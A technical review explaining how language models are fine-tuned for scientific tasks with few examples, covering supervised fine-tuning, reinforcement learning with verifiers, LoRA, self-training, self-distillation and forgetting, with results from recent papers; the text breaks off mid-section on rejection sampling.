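# Training language models on scientific tasks with very few examples: generated reasoning, self-distillation and data expansion

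## What does training on very few scientific examples involve?

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text, usually on solved examples of one kind of task. Many scientific tasks have few such examples. A physicist or a chemist may have a few hundred problems whose answers an expert has checked, or only a dozen. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to teach a model more from a small set than it would learn by just imitating the examples. Most of their experiments use small models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training changes).

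The largest systems can already do much of this work. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right for under $3 a problem. Small models remain interesting partly because researchers outside AI companies can study how they learn. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, point out that companies mostly keep their training data and intermediate results private. An academic group that wants to study how a model learns physics therefore has to train one it can afford.

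### Why checked examples are scarce

Expert time accounts for much of the shortage. For *FrontierScience*, a test set from OpenAI, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists for research tasks that would each take at least three to five hours to solve. At least two other experts reviewed every task, and the team dropped any question on which writer and reviewer could not agree. The team published 60 of more than 200 research questions and held back the rest to detect later whether models had seen the published ones. Chandra and colleagues drew on about thirty physicists for their 50 problems. Each problem had to bear on current research and have an answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Few results meet all of these conditions, since physicists tend to publish their valuable results, so contributors more often changed the parameters of a calculation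 from their own recent papers. Both collections are for testing models, but writing a training problem with a trustworthy answer takes similar labour.

In the laboratory sciences, characterising a single new material can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a company's account of its own materials-development platform. Materials also vary from sample to sample, so one reliable value often takes repeated measurements, according to *A comprehensive benchmark of active learning strategies with AutoML for small-sample regression* (Bi, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its nine experimental datasets, on concrete, metals and composites, hold between 240 and 1,110 samples each. These are tables of measurements, which conventional statistical models can use directly. Text that a language model could learn from is even scarcer in some areas. *General-Purpose Models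 for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest dataset in ChemPile, a large collection of chemistry text, has 1,935 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a three-millionth of the largest. It adds that existing chemistry data leave out failed experiments and the reasoning behind routine laboratory work. The missing reasoning matters most here, because a model learning to reason needs the steps as well as the result.

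"Very few" can mean anything from one example to about 1,000. Researchers have trained a model on a single problem. FrontierScience's research set and TheoPhysEval show what it takes to produce dozens of expert problems, and the materials datasets contain hundreds of examples. Woodward and colleagues, who had larger models write problems in quantum field theory, trained on sets of up to about 1,000. Even that is small for this field, where a subset of 10,000 examples can be considered small.

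### Next tokens, chains and the supervised loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To write an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The draw is random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Several of the training methods depend on this variation.

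Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or chain, before they answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a training target as a chain followed by a final answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of such a target. Write $x$ for the question, $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ for the tokens of the target and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

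$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before position $t$. Suppose the target is "the rate doubles", and the model gives its three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.22 (natural logarithms), and the model would produce the whole phrase 4% of the time. If training lifts the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.85 and 0.3, the loss falls to 1.88 and the phrase becomes a 15% event. Most of the original loss came from "doubles", the token the model least expected.

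The SFT loss has no term for correctness. It weights every target token equally, and a reasoning chain may be thousands of tokens long when the answer is only five, so SFT mostly trains the model to write chains like the ones supplied. If a chain contains a wrong step, SFT trains the model to produce that step too.

### Verifiers and reinforcement learning

A verifier accepts or rejects an answer. It can be an answer key, a program or another model. Woodward and colleagues require the model to put its final formula into a short Python function. A grader runs that function and a reference version on typically five inputs, and by default accepts the attempt if the outputs agree to within an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Chandra and colleagues also asked for numerical answers, because physicists can write one expression in many equivalent ways and because they preferred not to use a second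 language model as judge. Open-ended questions allow fewer kinds of verifier. For FrontierScience's research tasks, GPT-5 grades answers against a ten-point expert rubric, and seven points count as success. Checking the final answer takes little work, but it does not examine the reasoning.

With a verifier, a model can learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model tries a question several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less so. The older algorithm PPO needed a second trained model to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of training on chains, trace to the DeepSeekMath project, uses the average of the group instead. For $K$ attempts at one question with rewards $r_1,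 \dots, r_K$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,$$

where $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Woodward and colleagues show that, to a first approximation and ignoring a safeguard against overly large steps, the update amounts to SFT on the model's own correct attempts, with a push away from the incorrect ones.

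If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. A large training set can lose many questions this way and still be useful, but a set of twenty hard problems may leave the model almost nothing to learn from.

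### Changing all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536.

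This saving need not reduce accuracy when data are few. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. The learning rate (the size of each training step) had to be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, and adapters attached only to the model's attention layers did worse. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters sufficed. The company attributes this to the fact that an attempt scored right or wrong carries about one bit of information, whatever its length, whereas a supervised target can carry information at every token. A reinforcement learning run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model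 has 3 million parameters in which to store them.

Models with equal scores can still differ internally, though. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structure. An experiment with adapters is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of full fine-tuning.

### Measuring the result

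Because a model's answers to the same problem vary, researchers sample several per problem. Mean@k is the average success rate over $k$ attempts, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, its expected mean@5 is 25% and its pass@5 is $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%.

The gap between mean@k and pass@k over a whole test set also shows how a model's successes are spread across problems. Before any training on physics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model of Woodward and colleagues had a mean@5 of 39.4% and a pass@5 of 65.5% on their easy problems. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, pass@5 would have been about 92%, so it must have solved some problems reliably and others almost never. Training can raise mean@k with little change in pass@k by making the model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes.

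The choice of test problems matters as much as the metric. An in-domain test uses new problems of the kind the model was trained on, such as the 80 that Woodward and colleagues held out from each of their generated sets. An out-of-domain test uses other kinds of problems, which in their study included exercises adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, problems from theoretical physics manuscripts, and TPBench, a private set written by people. A model may do well in-domain because it has picked up the habits of the person or model that wrote the training problems.

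### Where the chains come from

Checked scientific examples often have a question and an answer but no reasoning. Teaching a model to reason through SFT requires written reasoning, and there are four ways to get it.

People can write the reasoning, but Chen and colleagues say this costs considerably more than labelling answers alone because it requires a lot of domain experts' time. Experts also tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them, which may be the ones a small model lacks.

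A stronger model, called the teacher, can write the reasoning that the small model, called the student, trains on. Woodward and colleagues sampled five chains of reasoning per problem from each of three larger open-weight models and kept those whose final answer passed the verifier, a procedure called rejection sampling. They could not use the leading commercial models because the companies hide the full chains.

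The small model can also write its own chains, usually with the same filter. This method, called self-training, needs no teacher and keeps the text close to what the model would normally write, but with a correctness filter it produces no chains for problems the model never solves.

The remaining possibility is to show the model the solution. Material that is available in training but not in use, such as a reference solution, is called privileged information. A model that sees it can write a new reasoning chain, which then serves as an SFT target. Yu and colleagues describe methods that use the reference answer to rewrite failed attempts. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) instead has the student attempt the problem after seeing only the question. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution added to its input. It computes next-token probabilities at each position of the student's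 attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This training is on-policy, meaning that it uses text the student has just produced.

Moving one distribution towards another requires a measure of the distance between them, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable the first makes each token than the second does. With $q$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the student,

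$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the teacher and student agree, and otherwise its value generally depends on the direction in which it is computed. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student puts 99% on one and 1% on the other, forward KL, the form above, is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. Forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL penalises it for putting high probability on tokens the teacher rates as unlikely, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. SFT is the special case of forward KL in which the "teacher" puts all its probability on the next token in the target text.

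The literature uses "self-distillation" in two senses. Song and Zheng use it for the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, which trains a model to match the predictions of a better-informed copy of itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, use it for ordinary SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples, with no informed copy. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) similarly uses "distillation" for SFT on answers that the model has checked itself. Below, "self-training" means fine-tuning on text that the model sampled itself, whatever the original paper calls it, and "self-distillation" means only matching the token probabilities of a copy, usually one that sees privileged information. The method in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which gives the teacher copy a solution that the model generated, is therefore self-distillation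 despite its title.

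## What can ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples teach, and what does it damage?

The simplest scientific use of SFT involves no reasoning. Researchers rewrite a table of measurements as questions about the properties of materials or molecules, with very short answers such as "soluble", and train the model on them. They tried this first, and it gives a baseline for the harder job of teaching a model to reason.

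### Predicting properties from small tables

Jablonka and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on small chemistry datasets. One task was to predict whether a mixture of several metals forms a single solid phase. With about 50 training examples, GPT-3 roughly matched a random forest (a conventional model that averages many decision trees) trained on more than 1,000. Alampara and colleagues add that the fine-tuned model also did well on compounds with no exact match in a Google search. This makes it less likely that the model was just recalling published values, but doesn't rule it out.

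GPT-3 had an advantage on small datasets, but conventional models often caught up as the datasets grew, at sizes that differed between properties. Van Herck and colleagues later repeated the approach in 22 chemistry case studies with three open models, and Alampara and colleagues summarise the results. The fine-tuned models reached 96% accuracy on the adhesive energy of polymers, against 90% for a random forest, and 95% on a protein task where they read the raw sequence. But in cases with only 15 training points, such as one on the synthesis of metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals), all the fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing.

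Class imbalance can also shrink the usable dataset. In a study of catalysts for a cleavage reaction, only 3.8% of the catalysts counted as good, and the researchers had to discard most of the others to balance the two classes. At that rate, a table of 500 catalysts would contain 19 good ones and yield a balanced training set of 38 rows. Noise did even more harm on one isomerisation reaction, where the models never gained useful predictive power, even after the researchers tuned the training settings. Models predicted polymerisation rates clearly better from SMILES, which writes a molecule as a string of characters, than from systematic chemical names.

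Some information is lost when data are converted to text. Using MatText, a test framework for materials, Alampara and colleagues found that language models, including a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, predicted well from a material's composition but made little use of the positions of its atoms. Neither adding geometric detail to the text nor pre-training on more data helped. For a table of several hundred measurements, then, a conventional model is the first thing to try, and a fine-tuned language model is worth the trouble only if it performs better.

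### A thousand chains

Two papers from early 2025 claimed that about 1,000 well-chosen reasoning chains can turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. *LIMO*, by Ye and colleagues, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 mathematics problems with carefully selected solutions. In the paper's first version, the model solved 57.1% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. *s1*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, trained the same model on 1,000 questions chosen from about 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, with reasoning chains from Google's Gemini.

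In *s1*, training on 1,000 selected questions gave 50.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Training on the full pool, 59 times as much data, gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer. A random 1,000 from the pool gave only 36.7%, four fewer correct answers than the selected set. Selection therefore seems to explain most of why 1,000 questions nearly matched the full pool, though a difference of four problems is not strong evidence.

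*OpenThoughts* (Guha and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that a 7-billion-parameter model's scores were still improving as its training data grew to 1.2 million reasoning chains. The team had first run more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to assemble such data. The final model scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These results are compatible, because LIMO's hypothesis is that a few demonstrations suffice if the model has already learned the necessary knowledge in pre-training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics may meet that condition for competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter model meets it less often, so it has more to gain from further examples. Neither LIMO nor *s1* shows that 1,000 chains are enough for a small model or for a subject that its pre-training covered thinly, and much scientific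 work involves both.

### Bringing out an ability and adding knowledge

One can test whether LIMO's condition holds in science by giving a model the relevant facts and measuring how much it improves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first fine-tuned each model on reasoning chains from the much larger DeepSeek-R1: about 462,000 on competition mathematics, about 512,000 on questions from online science forums, or both sets together. These datasets are large, but they allow a clean comparison because the mathematics chains contain almost no science. On a collection of ten science tests, the mathematics chains raised Qwen's score from 37.1 to 42.0, while the science chains raised it to 40.5. Most of what the training taught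 was therefore a way of working through problems that carried over between subjects.

The team then had DeepSeek-R1 answer the test questions, extracted general statements of fact from its reasoning chains, and put those statements in the prompt. A manual review of 300 chains found no statement that gave away part of an answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on GPQA and LabBench, a test of practical biology.

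| | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GPQA | Qwen, LabBench | Llama, LabBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 | 28.1 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Original model, facts from its own chains | 34.2 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 40.8 | 39.4 | 33.8 | 36.6 |
| Original model, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 43.9 | 48.7 |

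A page of facts helped the original models more than fine-tuning on almost a million reasoning chains did, and the two gains were largely additive. On LabBench, where questions depend on specialised knowledge, fine-tuning alone helped very little.

Listing relevant facts in the prompt might help by narrowing the model's search rather than by adding knowledge, since the list also shows which facts are relevant. Li and colleagues accept this objection, and one of their experiments suggests that it explains part of the gain. They took the facts that the mathematics-trained Qwen had used in its chains and tested both versions of the model on them. For the facts from GPQA, the original answered 72.3% correctly and the trained version 73.0%, so training had added almost no knowledge of them. Yet replacing the original model's own facts with the trained version's in the original's prompt raised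 its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.0% to 63.7%. Training on chains had therefore made the model better at retrieving facts it had already learned.

So fine-tuning on reasoning chains can bring out stored knowledge as well as reasoning skill, but it cannot bring out a fact that was never stored. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish missing knowledge from problems of execution within individual chains. They stopped models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters partway through a solution and sampled eight continuations. They classed the difficulty as one of execution if at least one continuation succeeded, and as one of knowledge if none did. They then took failed chains and inserted a prompt to reconsider ("Wait, let me double-check."), a relevant hint that did not contain the answer, or a hint meant for a different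 problem.

At the points where all continuations had failed, the relevant hint helped far more than the prompt to reconsider, and the unrelated hint did almost nothing. Such points were much more common in science than in mathematics. The labels are rough, because a model with a 10% chance of success will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so some failures labeled "knowledge" happen only because the problem is hard. But the contrast between the hints does not depend on the labels being exact. Smaller models also gained less from a good hint than larger ones, which makes hints a less effective way to make up for what a small model lacks in knowledge.

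Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it less accurate on facts it does. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-M could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. When the training set held only unfamiliar facts, test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% once the model had fitted the whole set. Stopping early avoided most of the loss but left most of the new facts unlearned. The study tested one model on short trivia questions, so its percentages should not be applied to a chemistry dataset, but the concern is still relevant there because new experimental results are by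 definition unfamiliar facts.

### Overfitting and forgetting

A model overfits when it improves on its training examples but gets worse on new ones of the same kind. With few examples, this can happen within minutes of training. In *Minifinetuning*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 270 million parameters on between 500 and 4,000 medical articles and tracked its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (the exponential of the average loss per token). After only a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning on 500 articles, the model predicted unseen medical text worse than it had before training. By the end of the run, it had seen each article about 32 times.

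Fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks, which is called forgetting, even with far more than a few examples. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 21,000 examples of instructions and responses. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 45.5% to 76.3%, but its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 36.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 60.4% to 51.4% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. At every size, the original model beat the fine-tuned one on six or seven of the eight tests.

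More passes over the data (epochs) increased both the gain and the damage. In a run on 215,000 examples, going from two passes to six raised instruction following from 71.0% to 80.8% but lowered all seven other scores, with MATH dropping from 37.3% to 30.0%. That dataset is hundreds of times larger than most scientific ones, so we can't infer from it how many passes are safe with 200 examples. The result does show that early stopping is a compromise, since it reduces forgetting by limiting how much the model learns.

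### When the reasoning disappears

A reasoning model can stop writing reasoning chains altogether if the fine-tuning data, like most scientific datasets, contain none. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target was a short explanation followed by the answer, with nothing in the separate block where these models normally write their chains. They trained low-rank adapters for three epochs and, every 100 steps, tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics and programming. They measured accuracy and how often a model wrote a complete, non-empty chain.

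After training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B no longer wrote reasoning chains in any of their chemistry answers, while their accuracy on chemistry rose to between 50% and 57%. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this change. For chemistry alone, the training might still count as a success, since both models answered these questions better without chains than they had before.

The damage appeared in mathematics, which the training had not covered. Qwen3-8B, trained in its default format, wrote a reasoning chain only 60% of the time and got 80% of the answers right. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a chain, so it was right only about half the time when it didn't. Part of that gap may reflect which questions still prompted a chain, but the model could clearly still do the mathematics and had become less likely to start reasoning.

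Training data without reasoning chains can either include an empty reasoning block or omit it, and this choice, which most people would leave at its default, had large effects. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains still reasoned on 71% of chemistry questions after fine-tuning with the empty block, but on none after fine-tuning without it. For Qwen3-8B, omitting the block was safer for mathematics. Olmo-3-7B failed differently, by starting chains and not finishing them. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but also slowed the learning of chemistry.

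Twist and colleagues tried two repairs. Masking keeps the empty block in the training text but excludes its tokens from the SFT loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it. The other repair has GPT-5 mini write a short chain for each question, which worked for 2,408 of the 2,674. For Qwen3-8B, both preserved the chains in mathematics and programming. Chemistry accuracy peaked at 44–47% with masking and 55% with the written chains. Nemotron-7B did better with masking. Olmo-3-7B responded worst to the written chains, completing a chain on only 22% of mathematics questions after training on them. Neither repair worked for all four models, so it is worth counting completed chains during training, although a completed chain doesn't prove that the model's answer depends on it.

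### Using the original model as an anchor

Forgetting is easier to prevent if the loss penalises departing from the original model. The classic remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. Replay works well, but the old data are seldom public. A frozen copy of the original model can replace the missing data, because its predictions reflect what it learned from them.

Minifinetuning does this by changing the target. Ordinary SFT asks for 100% probability on the next token of the training text. Belcak and colleagues ask only for enough to make that token the favourite. Let $q$ be the frozen copy's prediction at some position, $l$ the correct next token and $m$ the token that $q$ rates highest. If $m$ is not $l$, the new target is

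$$q' = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}_l, \qquad \alpha = \frac{q_m - q_l + \tau}{1 + q_m - q_l},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_l$ puts all its probability on $l$. This value of $\alpha$ makes the correct token lead the old favourite by exactly $\tau$, which the experiments set to 0.25. If the copy already favours the correct token, the target raises that token's probability by $\tau$, up to a maximum of 1. Training then minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_a q'_a \log \pi_\theta(a)$ between the target and the model.

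Suppose the frozen copy gives a wrong token 60%, the correct token 20% and all other tokens the remaining 20%. Then $\alpha = 0.65/1.4 \approx 0.46$, and the new target gives the correct token 57%, the wrong token 32% and the others 11%. All the incorrect tokens keep their relative proportions, so the target preserves most of the original model's predictions. With $\tau = 1$, the method reduces to ordinary SFT.

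On legal text, ordinary fine-tuning of a 1.1-billion-parameter model cut perplexity by 16.9% and raised perplexity on general text by 0.9%. Minifinetuning cut legal perplexity by 13.6% and raised general perplexity by 0.3%. For replay, the figures were 14.5% and 0.1%. Low-rank adapters, which many people use in the hope of limiting forgetting, did worse than all three on both measures, at 9.8% and 1.3%. In the 500-article experiment, minifinetuning kept some of its improvement to the end of the run. These results all concern predicting text in a new field. Belcak and colleagues did not test question answering or reasoning, and the forgetting they set out to prevent was small to begin with.

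Ambient SFT keeps the ordinary target and adds a second term. It uses temperature, a number $T$ that flattens a distribution: $p_T(a)$ is proportional to $p(a)^{1/T}$. At $T = 2.5$, the setting for most of the experiments, probabilities of 90% and 10% become about 71% and 29%. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the loss at each position is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0,T} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta,T}\big).$$

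The added term trains the new model to match the old one only after both models' output distributions are flattened by raising the temperature $T$. Flattening makes any two models more alike. If $\Delta$ is the spread, across tokens, of the difference between two models' raw scores, their KL divergence at temperature $T$ is at most $\Delta^2/8T^2$. At a moderate temperature, the original model is therefore a tolerable substitute for the ideal fine-tuned model, which is unavailable. At $T = 1$ the term pushes the new model to match the original fully, and as $T$ grows without limit the term vanishes and leaves ordinary SFT. In practice, a quarter of the training steps use the added term and the rest use the ordinary loss, which makes training about 10% slower.

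On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, Ambient SFT scored 42.2% on MATH and 57.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 36.4% and 51.4% for ordinary SFT. It scored lower on instruction following, at 71.0% against 76.3%. Averaged over the eight tests, Daras and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary SFT of 20.3% at 1.7 billion parameters and between 8.0% and 10.2% at the larger sizes. Much of this gain comes from avoiding damage that ordinary SFT causes. At 4 billion parameters, the model without fine-tuning still did better than Ambient SFT on six of the eight tests.

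The gains were smaller for reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 22,000 reasoning chains improved by 3.5% on average over ordinary SFT, but the full match at $T = 1$ made it 7.3% worse, presumably because learning long chains requires the model to move further from its starting point. In a separate experiment on raw text, the method helped a great deal with news and Python code but hardly at all with biomedical and computer science papers, which the original model predicted less well. The benefit of anchoring to the original model therefore depends on how well that model handles the field, and for unfamiliar science the anchor protects other abilities more than it speeds up learning. The smallest instruction and reasoning sets here had over 20,000 examples, so how either method behaves on 200 expert-written chains is an open question.

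### Putting the examples in the prompt

A few examples may be enough without training if they are placed in the prompt, and because the weights don't change, the model doesn't forget what it has already learned. Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, tested this on finding which quantities can vary independently in modified theories of gravity, a calculation that follows a known procedure but still requires care. They connected Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model since superseded, to the algebra program Maple and gave it nine problems, eight of them from a framework too new to have published solutions.

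With ten worked examples in the prompt, about 60,000 tokens, the model solved five problems. With three of those examples, chosen to be representative, it also solved five, though not the same five. With only a written description of the method, it solved three, did little of the calculation in Maple, and often could not settle on an approach.

The best result, seven out of nine, came after the physicists studied the failures, replaced one of the three examples with one that showed the step the model kept getting wrong, and added a few warnings. That score overstates how well the method works, because they tuned the prompt on the same nine problems they scored and ran each problem only once. The model followed the examples closely, and the two remaining failures reflected a gap in them. In both, the model did not vary an additional field, and the new set of examples no longer included a problem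 that contained one.

Small models have less to gain from prompts of this length. But in experiments by Li and colleagues, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters benefited from a page of facts, so the approach can help small models when they lack knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to query larger models for missing information partway through a chain of reasoning. The larger models received only the query, not the problem. On 1,158 hard problems, the small model's pass@8 rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, but it still needs the larger models every time it is used. Worked examples in a prompt also add computation at every use, because the model has to process them again for each question, whereas with fine-tuning it processes them only during training.

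### Predicting how many examples a task needs

Knowing whether a task needs 100 examples or 5,000 helps in deciding whether to pay experts to write more. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 30 tasks from science, medicine, law and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples for each. Performance improved sharply with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but barely changed on others until the training set was many times larger. The model's accuracy before training did not predict which tasks would improve with few examples.

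The similarity between the examples' gradients did predict it moderately well. The gradient for a labelled example gives the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. If the gradients of different examples point the same way, learning one helps with the others, so a few examples should teach the model a lot. Je and Raffel measure this similarity as the median cosine of the angles between gradients for 32 labelled examples, drawn from the tenth of the data on which the model is least confident.

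A linear fit turns this number into an estimate of data efficiency, $E$, the area under the curve of performance against training set size. Both axes run from 0 to 1, with size on a logarithmic scale up to 5,000. The assumed curve is

$$f(u) = u^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1-E}{E},$$

where $u$ is the position on the size axis; the area under $u^p$ is $1/(p+1)$, which equals $E$. Taking the axis to start at one example, a task with $E = 0.8$ reaches 90% of its possible improvement at about 270 examples. One with $E = 0.5$ needs about 2,100.

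The estimates of $E$ were off by 0.086 on average. For a target of 90% of the best achievable performance, following them led to about 700 unnecessary labels per task and one extra training run, compared with about 2,600 unnecessary labels when all 5,000 examples were labelled from the start. This reduction helps a company that can label thousands of items, but the typical error is larger than the entire dataset of a laboratory that can label only 100. The method may still help such a laboratory recognize a task of the slow kind. Most of the 30 tasks were classification or multiple choice, with no reasoning chains to learn. The linear fit also has to be redone for each family of models.

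The method also fails on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, where each new question is likely to depend on a fact that no earlier example contained. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, the model was still below about 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples. The assumed curve reaches its ceiling by 5,000 examples, so it did not fit these results.

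## How does a model build training data from its own correct answers?

Many sets of scientific problems have checked answers but no written reasoning. In self-training, the model generates that reasoning itself. It attempts every problem many times, and the attempts that end in the right answer become the training text.

### The procedure

One round has four steps:

1. Sample $k$ chains for each question, typically between 4 and 100, at a temperature high enough for the chains to differ.
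2. Compare each final answer with the answer key and discard the chains that got it wrong.
3. Remove duplicates, so that twenty copies of one solution don't count as twenty solutions.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining pairs of question and chain, with the ordinary SFT loss.

The next round returns to step 1 with the improved model, which may now solve questions it failed before. The best-known versions fine-tune the original model in each round rather than continuing from the previous round's weights. The rounds stop when accuracy on held-out questions stops rising.

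### Three early versions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied this loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, they put only ten worked examples in the prompt, with reasoning lightly edited from an earlier paper. The 9,741 training questions had answers but no reasoning. The model tried each question once. If it failed, it tried again with the correct answer marked in the prompt and wrote a chain of reasoning leading to that answer. The researchers then deleted the hint from the training text, as if the model had found the solution unaided. They repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

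| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR without hints beat fine-tuning on answers, even though it trained on only the 70% of questions that the model had answered correctly. With hints, GPT-J came within half a percentage point of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, hints made little difference, adding only 0.5% of the training questions to the data used. They helped more with multi-digit addition. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without hints, it made little progress on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

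Rejection sampling fine-tuning takes many samples per question and runs only one round. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested it on LLaMA models in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model on the 7,473 human-written solutions in GSM8K, then used the fine-tuned model to sample 100 reasoning chains per question. They removed chains with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, along with duplicates, meaning chains with the same equations in the same order. Finally, they trained the original model on the human solutions and the remaining chains together.

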